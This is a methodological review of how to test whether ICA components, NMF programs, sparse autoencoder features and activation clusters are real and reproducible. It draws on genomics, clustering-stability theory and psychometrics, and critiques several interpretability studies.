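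Icasso, a method from brain imaging, runs ICA many times and clusters the components from all the runs together. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied it to FastText word embeddings, which are vectors that a shallow network learns for each word. They ran ICA ten times on 300-dimensional vectors for 50,000 words, measured the similarity of two components by the absolute correlation of their values across words, and merged the 3,000 components into 300 clusters. Each cluster $C$ gets a quality index,

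$$I_q(C)=\text{average similarity within } C-\text{average similarity between } C \text{ and all other components}.$$

The index exceeded 0.8 for 118 clusters in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. At that cutoff, fewer than four in ten components were reproducible, although the data never changed. The within-cluster average includes each component's similarity to itself, so a component that appears in only one run and forms its own cluster scores close to 1. The index therefore needs to be read alongside the number of runs in the cluster.

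Two other studies repeated ICA on embeddings and compared the runs directly. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) compares two runs on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors and finds that a large proportion of components correlate strongly with exactly one component of the other run. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) runs ICA from eight starting points on modern text-embedding models. The component of interest was usually the same in every run, but for Ukrainian text in the model bge-m3, six runs agreed on one component and the other two on a different one. Pooling the components would reveal this split, whereas averaging their similarities would only give a mediocre score.

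These studies show that repeated ICA works on vectors learned by networks, but they used one vector per word or text, not the activations inside a language model. Li and colleagues also tried ICA on BERT, whose vectors depend on context. ICA failed to converge, which they attributed mainly to too little data.

Gene researchers often prefer non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of cells and genes as the product of two smaller nonnegative tables. One contains the gene programs, or sets of genes that are active together, and the other contains how much each cell uses each program. They correspond roughly to an SAE's decoder directions and feature activations. In 2004, Brunet and colleagues applied consensus clustering to NMF by assigning each sample to its strongest program and recording how often each pair of samples shared a program across runs, which discards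 how each sample mixes programs. Researchers who study mutational signatures, the patterns that causes such as sunlight leave in a tumor's DNA, kept the mixtures. They reran NMF on resampled mutation counts and clustered the resulting components.

Kotliar, Veres and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying gene expression programs of cell-type identity and cellular activity*, adapted the signature procedure to single cells and called it consensus NMF. They used the same data in every run and changed only the seed. On simulated cells, individual runs often split one true program into several components or merged several programs into one. Their procedure scales every component to length 1, pools the components from all runs, and measures each one's average distance to its nearest neighbors. The number of neighbors is 30% of the number of runs, so a component has to appear in roughly 30% of runs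 to be kept. After discarding the outliers, the procedure clusters the remaining components and takes the median of each cluster as the consensus program. It then holds the programs fixed and recomputes how much each cell uses them.

In a simulation where the true programs were known, Kotliar and colleagues found that consensus NMF recovered them more often than a single run did. For a program shared by several cell types, it found 61% of the genes at an FDR of 5%, compared with 56% for a clustering that had access to the true cell types. But it missed some programs of rare cell types unless they were very distinct. Kotliar and colleagues also warn against choosing the number of programs by maximum stability, which would have given the wrong number in their simulation.

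Consensus NMF is now routine. For example, *Epigenetic modulation of stromal cell states underpins pathological tissue niches*, a study of Crohn's disease, runs NMF 100 times, drops 5% of the components as outliers, and chooses 17 programs by weighing stability against reconstruction error.

### Running the procedure on decoder directions

The following adaptation to SAEs is a proposal, not an established protocol. It uses ten SAEs with 16,384 features each, trained on 768-dimensional activations:

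1. Train the ten SAEs on the same activations with different seeds. Remove features that never fire, scale every decoder direction to length 1, and pool the directions, of which there are up to 163,840.
2. For each direction, find the three closest directions from other SAEs, three being 30% of ten. Discard the direction if their average distance is above a cutoff.
3. Cluster the remaining directions, with at most one direction per SAE in each cluster. Consensus NMF has no such limit, but without it, near-duplicates within one SAE would count as recurrence.
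4. Take the median direction of each cluster and rescale it to length 1.
5. Hold these consensus directions fixed, refit the activations with nonnegative amounts of them, and measure the explained variance.

The cutoff in step 2 can't come from the gene studies. For vectors of length 1, a distance $D$ corresponds to a cosine of $1-D^2/2$. Kotliar and colleagues used cutoffs between 0.03 and 0.10, which correspond to cosines of 0.995 and above, while the usual SAE threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a distance of 0.77. The choice would change the result a great deal, so it makes sense to set the cutoff from the gap between the high and low clusters of similarity scores and report results for several values. The signs of the directions should stay as they are. Kotliar and colleagues flip signs only for ICA, whose components can come out with either sign.

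Each consensus feature gets two scores. Recurrence is the share of SAEs with a direction in its cluster, and tightness is the average cosine between those directions. A feature with counterparts in eight of the ten SAEs would have a recurrence of 0.8. Icasso's quality index would add little, because it subtracts the average similarity to directions outside the cluster, and this is close to zero when almost all of them are nearly perpendicular to the cluster. Similarity to the nearest other cluster is more informative, since it shows whether two consensus features might be versions of the same feature.

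The recurrence score resembles the reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues. Their measure needs no clustering, but it doesn't require a feature's matches to resemble each other. Clustering with a strict enough cutoff would separate dissimilar matches and give each group its own score.

Training the extra SAEs takes most of the compute. Storing the cosines for all of the roughly 13 billion pairs of directions in the ten SAEs would take 54 gigabytes, and 96 SAEs would need about 5 terabytes. A program can avoid this by storing only each direction's nearest neighbors. The consensus matrix of Monti and colleagues is harder to store because it compares items instead of components, and a million tokens have 500 billion pairs. *Fast and interpretable consensus clustering via minipatch learning* calls ordinary consensus clustering computationally prohibitive for tens of thousands of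 cells and genes, and uses tiny subsamples instead.

The bigger difference from gene programs is that the filter would remove much more. Kotliar and colleagues discard a minority of stray components, whereas most features in Paulo and Belrose's Llama SAEs appeared in only one run. The consensus directions might therefore reconstruct the activations poorly, which is why step 5 measures explained variance. The filter would also discard features that change from run to run but together span a recurring subspace. Feature splitting is another difficulty. If half of the SAEs have one feature for legal text and the other half have separate features for statutes and court opinions, all three directions appear in five of the ten runs and survive the filter. The consensus dictionary would then contain both the general feature and its parts, a combination no single SAE learned.

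### Stable clusters in data that have none

Consensus clustering can find distinct, stable clusters in data that has none. In one simulation, about 300 artificial samples fill a disc evenly, and k-means is run on 250 random subsets, each with 80% of the samples. The consensus matrices show clear blocks for two, three and four clusters, and seven or eight clusters look even more stable. When the samples fill a square instead, four clusters are especially stable, probably because the corners fix their positions.

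Correlated genes have a similar effect. A consortium used consensus clustering to help sort 202 glioblastomas, a type of brain tumor, into four subtypes. Simulated patients drawn from a single Gaussian distribution with the same correlations between genes give a four-cluster consensus matrix as crisp as the one from the real tumors. The crisp matrix is therefore not evidence for the subtypes, though they may still be real. The same check could be run on a neural network using Li's surrogate activations, which keep only the covariance of the real ones.

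A common way of confirming subtypes in new patients also fails. Researchers pick the genes that best separate the clusters and check whether those genes form the same blocks in a second dataset. When this was tried with clusters found in a simulated dataset that had no real ones, the blocks still appeared in all nine of the other simulated datasets, because genes that are correlated in one dataset are correlated in the next. Picking the neurons that best separate clusters of activations, then looking for the same pattern in new text, also risks confirming clusters that aren't real.

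*A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, 2006) explains why this happens. It proves that if an algorithm minimizes a loss, as k-means does, and the loss has a single best solution, then with enough data the result is stable whether or not the data contain clusters. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best solution for any $k$ cuts the interval into $k$ equal pieces, so k-means is stable for every $k$. Prediction strength has the same problem here, because with enough data the training and test centers nearly coincide and the score approaches 1 for every $k$.

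Their second example shows that a small change in the data can make the wrong number of clusters stable. Half of the points are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16, forming two obvious clusters. With $k=3$, k-means has to split one of them, and both choices are equally good. The centers are at 2, 13 and 15 in one solution and at 1, 3 and 14 in the other, and the result switches between samples. If slightly more than half of the points lie in the upper interval, splitting that interval becomes the single best solution, so three clusters are stable even though the data still form two. Since real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, Ben-David and colleagues conclude that stability is a poor guide to the number of clusters.

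Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that clusters are stable if few points lie near their boundaries. Clusters can also be stable when many points lie there, so stability alone doesn't prove that there are gaps between clusters.

The theorem is especially relevant to activations because a researcher can collect millions of them. Two random halves of ten million activations have almost the same distribution, so an algorithm that finds the best solution will return almost the same clusters from both. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) stresses that in practice k-means often gets stuck in a solution that is only locally best. SAE training has the same limitation, so differences between SAE seeds can persist however much data there is. When seeds agree, the cause may be the shape of the activations or the design of the SAE.

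### Comparing stability with a null, and current practice

The main reply is to compare the stability score with the score on data without clusters. Von Luxburg describes several versions. In one, a researcher shuffles each dimension of the data separately, clusters the shuffled data in the same way, and divides the real instability by the shuffled instability. This also corrects for the tendency of instability to rise with the number of clusters, even in structureless data. However, shuffling removes all correlations between dimensions, and the glioblastoma simulation shows that correlations alone can produce convincing clusters, so a null with the same covariance as the real data is stricter. John, Watson and colleagues (2020) found that the original consensus clustering method favors too many clusters and produces many false positives, so in *M3C* they add simulated reference datasets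 to it.

Another improvement is to measure how crisp the matrix is instead of judging it by eye. The measure is the proportion of ambiguous pairs, which are pairs whose consensus is not close to 0 or 1, for example between 0.1 and 0.9. In the six-item example, the five pairs that include D are ambiguous, which is a third of all 15. In simulations, this measure identified the right number of clusters more often than several older ones, but showing that there are clusters at all still requires a comparison with a null.

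Wycik, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *Cluster Analysis with Resampling for Validation and Exploration (CARVE)* that most analyses report one clustering without any validation, and that the rest rely mainly on indices that reward compact, well-separated clusters. Their software package, CARVE, tests many clustering methods and settings together. In each round, it draws two random subsets, clusters both, and measures how well the clusterings agree on the items they share. It measures agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for random ones. CARVE also trains a classifier to predict the clusters of the first subset, applies it to the items left out, and compares the predictions with a new clustering of those items. By default, it chooses the largest number of clusters whose stability is within one standard error of the best.

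Wycik and colleagues tested CARVE on six kinds of simulated data. With heavy-tailed clusters and more than 1,500 irrelevant dimensions, its default choice had an agreement score of 0.88 with the true clusters, while none of the four older indices exceeded 0.72. When the clusters were simple and round, however, it found the right number in only 30% of the hardest datasets, compared with 70% for one older index. Every simulation had five true clusters, and the candidate numbers ranged from three to seven. The tests therefore don't show what CARVE does when there are no clusters, the case that undermined consensus clustering. To cover that case, a researcher has to add a significance test against a single-cluster null.

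*Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting aside test data before any other step and repeating the analysis with different reasonable ways of preparing the data. For activations, that would include repeating it with and without centering, and with and without scaling to equal length. Accurate models need these checks too, since Gan and colleagues found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretations, though they only studied tabular data.

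CARVE's tests used simulations and biomedical data, so its defaults may not suit activations. Its default classifier is a random forest with 100 trees, which Wycik and colleagues found too weak for data with many dimensions. They advise more trees or a different classifier. For activations with 768 or 2,304 dimensions, a low prediction score could reflect the classifier's limits even when the clusters are real.

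## Testing whether clusters exist, and the clusters reported in neural networks

Testing whether clusters exist requires cluster-free data for comparison. Researchers can generate this data in several ways, and their choice determines what a positive result means.

### Three tests and their nulls

The gap statistic, from Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, starts from $W_k$, the total squared distance from the items to the centers of their clusters when there are $k$ clusters. $W_k$ falls as $k$ grows even in structureless data, because more centers leave every item closer to one. The gap statistic therefore compares it with the value for points spread evenly over a box that covers the data:

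$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=E^*[\log W_k]-\log W_k,$$

where $E^*$ is the average over many simulated boxes. The usual rule picks the smallest $k$ whose gap is at most one standard error below the gap for $k+1$.

In the earlier example of two groups of points, one spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other between 12 and 16, three clusters could be stable. The gap statistic gets this case right. With many points, the average squared distances to the nearest center are:

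| Clusters | Data | Even spread from 0 to 16 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 21.3 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 5.33 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.37 | 1.05 |

For one-dimensional data, the uniform distribution is the strictest null because it gives the largest spurious drop in $W_k$ of any log-concave distribution, a family of single-peaked shapes that includes the Gaussian. No distribution is strictest in two or more dimensions, so the box is only a convention. The standard software, described in R Documentation's *clusGap*, can rotate the box to the data's main axes, but the box still fits poorly if the data lie near a curved surface. Such data effectively occupy fewer dimensions than the box, which makes their $W_k$ fall faster, so the gap can keep growing even when there are no clusters. John and colleagues found that the gap rose continuously on real tumor data, regardless of the data's structure.

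SigClust, which Yufeng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, tests the null hypothesis that the data come from a single Gaussian. It splits the data in two with k-means and computes the cluster index, which *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) defines as the variation within the two clusters divided by the total variation. It then fits one Gaussian to the data, draws perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets from it and splits each the same way. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a smaller index than the real one. The index is hard to interpret without this comparison. Splitting a one-dimensional Gaussian down the middle gives an index of $1-2/\pi$, or 0.36, so in one dimension a split that removes 64% of the variation is no evidence of two clusters. For a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions in 768 dimensions, the same split gives 0.9992.

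A rejection means the data don't come from one Gaussian, which is weaker than saying they form clusters. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) points out that evenly spread or heavy-tailed data may not count as a single cluster in this sense. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) therefore uses a single-peaked null that need not be Gaussian. SigClust can also miss clusters. In *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023), it fails to confirm a small group of outliers next to a large cluster, because k-means can often reduce the variation more by cutting the large cluster in half. This is a problem for any group of tokens that makes up a tiny share of the text.

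Rejecting a Gaussian null is also weak evidence of clusters in activations, since the sparse sums that the superposition hypothesis describes are not Gaussian. With millions of tokens, SigClust could easily reject its null even if the tokens formed no separate groups. One proposal for a closer null, not yet an established test, is to shuffle each SAE feature's activations across tokens, independently of the other features, and decode the result. This keeps the features and removes only their tendency to occur together.

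M3C, the method of John and colleagues, tests stability instead of tightness. For each number of clusters, it runs consensus clustering on data simulated from a single Gaussian with the same correlations as the real data, and checks how often the simulated data have as few ambiguous pairs as the real data. Two published sets of disease subtypes, seven for lupus and seven for breast cancer, failed this test. Their lowest p-values for any number of clusters were 0.15 and 0.27. A glioblastoma dataset passed, with p = 0.00059 for four clusters, so those tumors form more stable groups than correlations alone would produce.

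M3C tests every number of clusters from two to ten, so a Bonferroni correction for nine tests would lower the p-value cutoff from 0.05 to 0.0056. The glioblastoma result would still be significant, but an ovarian cancer result with a p-value of 0.0078 would not. M3C also reports p-values as small as 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, which would take an impractical number of simulations to measure directly. It estimates them by fitting a beta distribution to the simulated scores and extrapolating into the tail.

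### Double dipping

After finding clusters, researchers usually want to know what distinguishes them, so they test each gene or neuron for a difference between clusters. The test is circular if they used the same data to define the clusters, a problem statisticians call double dipping.

Suppose someone draws 200 numbers from a standard Gaussian and splits them at the median. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80, while the standard deviation within each half is only 0.60. A t-test gives

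$$t=\frac{1.60}{0.60\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}}\approx 18.7,$$

and a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵, although there is only one population. The test assumes that the numbers didn't influence who went into which group, and here they decided it completely. More data makes the p-value even smaller. Requiring a large effect doesn't help either, because the halves differ by 2.6 within-group standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 already counts as large.

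The error also affects any variable correlated with the one that defined the split. A second neuron that has a correlation of 0.3 with the first would typically differ between the two halves with a p-value of about 0.0006. FDR procedures assume the p-values are valid, so they don't remove the error.

Holding out data doesn't make this test valid. Suppose the researcher finds the median in one half of the sample and tests the other half. The new items need group labels too, and the only way to assign them is by which side of the median they fall on, so the two new groups again differ by about 1.6. The early split into training and test data that Chang and colleagues recommend can still show that a clustering generalizes.

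### Three remedies and their assumptions

Lucy Gao, Jacob Bien and Daniela Witten correct the p-value itself, an approach known as selective inference. Imagine sliding two clusters toward or away from each other along the line between their centers. At some distances the algorithm would still return the same two clusters, and at others it would not. Their p-value uses only the distances at which it would:

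$$p=P(\text{distance}\ge\text{observed distance}\mid\text{the algorithm returns these clusters}).$$

They worked this out for hierarchical clustering, and later work extended it to k-means. The method assumes that the items are independent and that each is Gaussian around its own mean, with a known covariance. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so p-values computed on activations could still be too small.

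Isabella Grabski, Kelly Street and Rafael Irizarry (2023) test whether clusters of single cells are distinct. They build on *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014), which extends SigClust to every branch of a tree of clusters. At each branch they fit a model of one cell population, simulate data from it, cluster the simulated data in the same way, and compare how well the two sides separate in the real and simulated data. Because both datasets are clustered, the comparison accounts for the separation that clustering creates by itself. The p-value depends on how well the model describes a single population. Their model describes gene counts, and SAE features would need a different one because they are zero on most tokens and can take any positive value on the rest. The method also doesn't test which genes differ.

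Data thinning turns each observation into two independent ones. If $X$ is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$, the researcher draws noise $Z$ with mean zero and the same variance, then forms $X+Z$ and $X-Z$. Their covariance is $\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0$, so the first can define the clusters and the second can test them. In the median example, the p-value would then fall below 0.05 only 5% of the time. But the result depends heavily on $\sigma^2$. If the true variance is 1 and the researcher assumes it is 0.5, the two copies have a correlation of 1/3, and the typical p-value drops to about 0.0001.

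It isn't clear what $\sigma^2$ should be for activations. A network computes essentially the same activation each time it processes the same text, so there is no measurement noise to estimate. The relevant variance is between tokens within a cluster, and estimating it requires knowing the clusters. Using labels from outside the activations, such as the language of a prompt, avoids this problem.

### From single-cell markers to SAE features

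Single-cell researchers often link each cell to its nearest neighbors, use the Leiden algorithm to divide the resulting graph into densely connected communities, and then double dip by testing every gene for differences between those communities. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies this pipeline to language models, with prompts in place of cells and SAE features in place of genes. Its AI agent, FeatureFinder, links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbors, runs Leiden, and uses a rank-sum test to find "marker" features that are more active in one community of prompts than in the others.

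FeatureFinder may double dip, depending on which groups its test compares, and the paper's descriptions conflict. The method section describes a test that compares prompts that have a given label, such as French, with all other prompts. Those labels don't depend on the activations, so that test would not be circular. An appendix instead describes markers "per cluster". Finding those would reuse the activations that defined the clusters, and the paper mentions no split of the data. The first description is probably accurate, since the program saves its markers by label and Marin-Llobet and Ferrando list the need for labeled prompts as a limitation.

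The validation of the markers may also be circular. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show that the markers are more active on prompts from their own category than on random controls (p < 10⁻⁴). But they don't mention using new prompts for this check, and a feature selected for a difference will show it again on the same prompts. The p-values also do little to narrow the list. For five language families, 8,353 candidates passed the statistical filters, and a language model acting as a judge kept only 69 of them.

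Agreement with earlier work is better evidence. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the pipeline on the neurons of a small transformer trained to have mostly zero weights, in which another team had identified four neurons that handle quotation marks. The pipeline recovered two of the four. One of the two it missed fires for both single and double quotes, so it doesn't distinguish the two categories and the pipeline was unlikely to find it.

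The evidence for the clusters themselves is weaker. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the Leiden communities matched the languages with an adjusted Rand index of 0.315, compared with 0.118 for k-means. In a sensitivity analysis with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language instead of 500, the index was between 0.016 and 0.031 for all 18 settings. That is close to the value for random groups, so the clusters are not stable in any useful sense. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller dataset and call the clustering robust, because another agreement score, normalized mutual information, stayed between 0.151 and 0.175. But that score isn't corrected for chance and tends to rise with the number of clusters. The default setting returned 271 clusters for the 17 languages, and the setting with the highest score returned 396.

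The benchmark includes a baseline that assigns prompts to groups at random. This tests whether the communities match the languages, but not whether communities exist. Leiden also finds communities in random graphs, so testing whether they exist would require simulating prompts from a single population, as in the method of Grabski and colleagues.

### Clusters of reasoning steps

In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) clustered tokens instead of prompts. They ran k-means with 50 clusters on layer 17 activations recorded while Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, processed written reasoning about problems such as finding the shortest round trip through several cities. Many clusters were easy to interpret. One covered tokens in steps for choosing the nearest city, and another covered comparisons and checks.

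Lippl and colleagues then varied the layer, the number of clusters and the number of responses. For each version, they counted how often every response used each cluster, computed how much the responses differed in these counts, and correlated these differences between versions. The correlation between the versions with 50 and 100 clusters was above 0.98. Layers 10 to 25 gave similar differences, and clusters fitted to five responses gave nearly the same differences as those fitted to 25 or 50 (a correlation of 0.99). Token assignments to clusters were also consistent when the fit used at least five responses.

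These checks support comparisons between responses, but they would probably give similar results if the activations formed one continuous cloud. Histograms with 50 and 100 bins also agree closely about which samples are similar, even though the bin edges are arbitrary. Consistent assignments don't show that clusters exist either, because k-means can be stable on data without clusters. None of the checks includes a comparison with cluster-free data. Lippl and colleagues chose 50 clusters partly by looking for an elbow, the point where the curve of $W_k$ flattens. The gap statistic was meant to replace that judgment.

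Lippl and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence that the clusters capture something the model uses. For each cluster, they averaged the outputs of 35 attention heads over its tokens and added the resulting vector to the model's activations during new problems. The vector for the nearest-city cluster raised the share of routes that follow the nearest-city rule by 56%, and the vector for generating routes raised the number of different routes by 144%. Both figures come from the best combination of layer and strength. With one fixed layer and strength for all vectors, the number of different routes still rose by 58%, but the nearest-city effect was only 0.7%, which they attribute to the nearest-city vector working better at earlier layers. Steering shows that the average over a group of tokens is a useful direction, which can be true even if no gap separates those tokens from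 the rest.

### Weight clusters and co-firing features

Earlier work on clusters in networks did use nulls. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues treated neurons as points in a graph and the absolute weights between them as the strengths of the links. They divided the graph into groups with a low normalized cut,

$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i}\frac{\text{strength of links leaving group } i}{\text{strength of all links attached to group } i}.$$

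If a group has a total link strength of 10, and 2 of that goes to other groups, the group adds 0.2 to the sum. Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with randomly initialized ones and with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. The trained networks typically had clearer groups than the initialized ones, and often clearer than the shuffled copies.

Shuffling is the more demanding comparison because it keeps the distribution of the weights. Training can produce a few large weights among many small ones, which alone can make a network easier to divide. If a trained network is easier to divide than its shuffled copies, its groups depend on how the weights are arranged. However, shuffling also evens out connection strength across neurons, so the trained network might be easier to divide just because some of its neurons have much stronger connections than others. The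 cut measures only connections, not whether each group does a separate job.

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li, Max Tegmark and colleagues used spectral clustering to group the features of a Gemma-2-2B SAE by how often they fired in the same blocks of 256 tokens. They called the groups lobes, one of which was mostly active on code and mathematics. To check whether features in the same lobe also have similar decoder directions, they clustered the decoder directions separately. The agreement with the lobes was 954 standard deviations above the level for randomly permuted labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its decoder direction did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions.

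Such numbers show that features that fire together tend to have similar directions, but not that the lobes are separate. Suppose the features lay along a continuous line from code to fiction, and neighbors on the line fired together and had similar directions. Splitting the features in two by co-firing or by direction would give nearly the same halves, and a permutation test would overwhelmingly reject chance, even though there would be no boundary between the halves. The number of standard deviations also grows with the number of features, so it is a poor measure of the relationship's strength. Testing for separate lobes would require a null that keeps the gradual relationship and removes only the gaps.

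### A two-cluster claim about model outputs

The same questions apply to clusters in text that models write. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed just two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". This is the best-known example they gave to argue that language models behave like an "Artificial Hivemind". The clusters are groups of responses, which a separate embedding model converted to vectors, and not groups of features inside the 25 models.

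Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected new responses from 15 models on 12 topics and also reanalyzed responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. These were 2,150 responses from 43 models, a different set from the one behind the original plot. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the number of clusters in three ways:

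| Method | New responses, by topic | Shared responses about time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model, with a penalty for each added parameter (BIC) | 22–41 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions | 6–17 | 5 |
| Largest gap in the spectrum of a neighbor graph | 4–23 | 4 |

The mixture-model figures are for embeddings cut to 128 dimensions. None of the methods chose two clusters at these settings, though the two methods other than the mixture model gave that few at some deliberately coarse settings. The estimates for the shared responses still range from 4 to 42, so the analysis rejects the reported number without establishing another. A mixture model adds components whenever they improve the fit enough, so it may use several to fit one irregular cluster. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the other two methods are not formal tests.

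The original impression came from a two-dimensional plot. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variance, so such a plot would hide most of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each response compared time to, which avoids embeddings. A river appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the shared ones. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the shared responses and ranked third or lower among the comparisons.

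## Psychometric tests of whether a factor replicates

Psychologists face the replication problem with dimensions instead of groups. People who say they enjoy parties also tend to say that they talk a lot and make friends easily. Factor analysis explains such correlations by a few unobserved quantities, the factors, of which extraversion is an example. If the vector $x$ holds one person's answers to all the questions, the model is

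$$x=\nu+\Lambda\xi+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\nu$ holds the average answers, $\xi$ holds the person's scores on the factors, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the answers that the factors don't explain. The matrix $\Lambda$ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each answer depends on each factor. If "I enjoy parties" has a loading of 0.8 on extraversion, a person one standard deviation above average in extraversion will tend to answer it 0.8 standard deviations above average.

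An SAE decoder has nearly the same equation, with tokens in place of people and the numbers in the activation vector in place of answers. A column of $\Lambda$ corresponds to a decoder direction, and a factor score to a feature activation. But a personality test might summarize 60 answers with five factors, and everyone has some score on all five. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues describe 768 numbers with 16,384 features, nearly all of which are zero on any given token. Methods for comparing factors therefore transfer to SAEs better than methods for counting them.

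### Counting the factors that exceed chance

The correlation matrix of $p$ variables has $p$ eigenvalues, each of which is the variance along one of the data's main axes. The eigenvalues average 1. An old rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but it keeps too many factors, because in a finite sample even unrelated variables have some eigenvalues above 1.

John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, replaces the fixed cutoff with a simulated one. As *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes it, the researcher repeatedly simulates independent variables with the same variances as the real ones and computes their eigenvalues. The researcher keeps the first factor if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the simulated first eigenvalues, then compares the second factor with the simulated second eigenvalues in the same way, and stops at the first factor that fails.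 Horn used the mean instead of the 95th percentile. A popular variant shuffles each column of the real data separately, as does one of the nulls for clusters.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies the shuffled version to language models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, enough to pass the old rule. But the 95th percentile over 10,000 shuffles was 1.92, so the analysis keeps only one factor.

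For activations, the researcher would shuffle each dimension's values across tokens. With $n$ independent tokens, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is about

$$\left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2 .$$

For 768 dimensions, this is 1.63 with 10,000 tokens and 1.06 with a million. With enough tokens, parallel analysis reduces to the old rule, and almost any axis with above-average variance passes. The count also can't exceed 768, so it can't measure how many features a network keeps in superposition. A more promising but untested use is to count the axes of joint firing that exceed chance, using the shuffled SAE features proposed earlier for clusters as the null.

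Strong factors can hide weak ones, a problem that *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) calls shadowing. Suppose one factor accounts for half of the variance in the 768 dimensions. The remaining eigenvalues average 0.5, so a factor twice as strong as that average has an eigenvalue of 1.0 and fails the 1.06 cutoff, even though it is well above the noise. One remedy is to subtract each accepted factor from the data before testing the next.

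### Split halves and Tucker's coefficient

To find out whether a factor replicates, psychologists split the sample into random halves, run the factor analysis on each and compare the loadings. The usual measure is Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings $x_i$ and $y_i$ on the same questions,

$$\phi=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}} ,$$

which is the cosine similarity of the two columns. The factors need matching first, even when there are only five. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, analyzed 1,000 heavily overlapping subsets of one personality survey, and 449 of them returned the five factors in a different order from the first subset.

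A split-half score gives a realistic upper limit for other comparisons. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) compares the factors in simulated survey answers with those in human answers. Two random halves of the human sample agree at 0.988 on one questionnaire and 0.984 on another, so a simulation can't be expected to score higher.

The equivalent for SAEs is to train one on each half of the text. Suppose an SAE trained on code and one trained on prose agree at 0.60. If two SAEs trained on separate halves of the prose agree at only 0.65, the change of subject explains little of the disagreement. The SAEs trained on the two halves should use different seeds, because shared starting weights alone can produce agreement.

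High congruence doesn't make a factor valid. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) got split-half congruence values of at least 0.957 from language models' descriptions of themselves, but the descriptions barely correlated with human ratings of the models' behavior.

### Whether 0.7 is too lenient

Psychometricians usually want a congruence of 0.85 to 0.95 before they treat two factors as the same, whereas SAE studies often accept 0.7. The gap is wider than the numbers suggest:

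| Cosine | Angle | Squared length in common | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | Equivalent factors |
| 0.85 | 32° | 72% | Fair similarity |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% | A match, in SAE studies |

The psychometric cutoffs are conventions too. Lovik and colleagues call them mostly rules of thumb and report general agreement only that factors with a congruence coefficient below 0.80 are not congruent. The best-known cutoffs come from comparing the coefficient with experts' judgments of whether two factors looked alike.

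The SAE cutoff is stricter than the psychometric one when each is compared with chance. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) extracted six factors from 19 measured properties of user prompts, then repeated the analysis after shuffling every column of the data. The shuffled factors still had an average congruence of 0.38, with a 95th percentile of 0.67, so a cutoff of 0.7 would barely exclude chance in that study. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14.

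This advantage disappears if the vectors share a common component. Two unrelated lists of loadings, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, have a cosine of about 0.75 because every entry is positive. Decoder directions have entries of both signs, but they could all point partly toward the average activation. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.84 with the average have a cosine of about 0.7 with each other, even if they have nothing else in common. Removing the average direction before matching would show whether it accounts for the similarity.

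But the psychometric cutoffs are meant to show that two factors deserve the same name, not just that they match better than chance. Having many dimensions doesn't justify a lower cutoff for that purpose. At a cosine of 0.7, about half of one direction's squared length is orthogonal to the other, so the match is good evidence that two features are related but weak evidence that they are the same.

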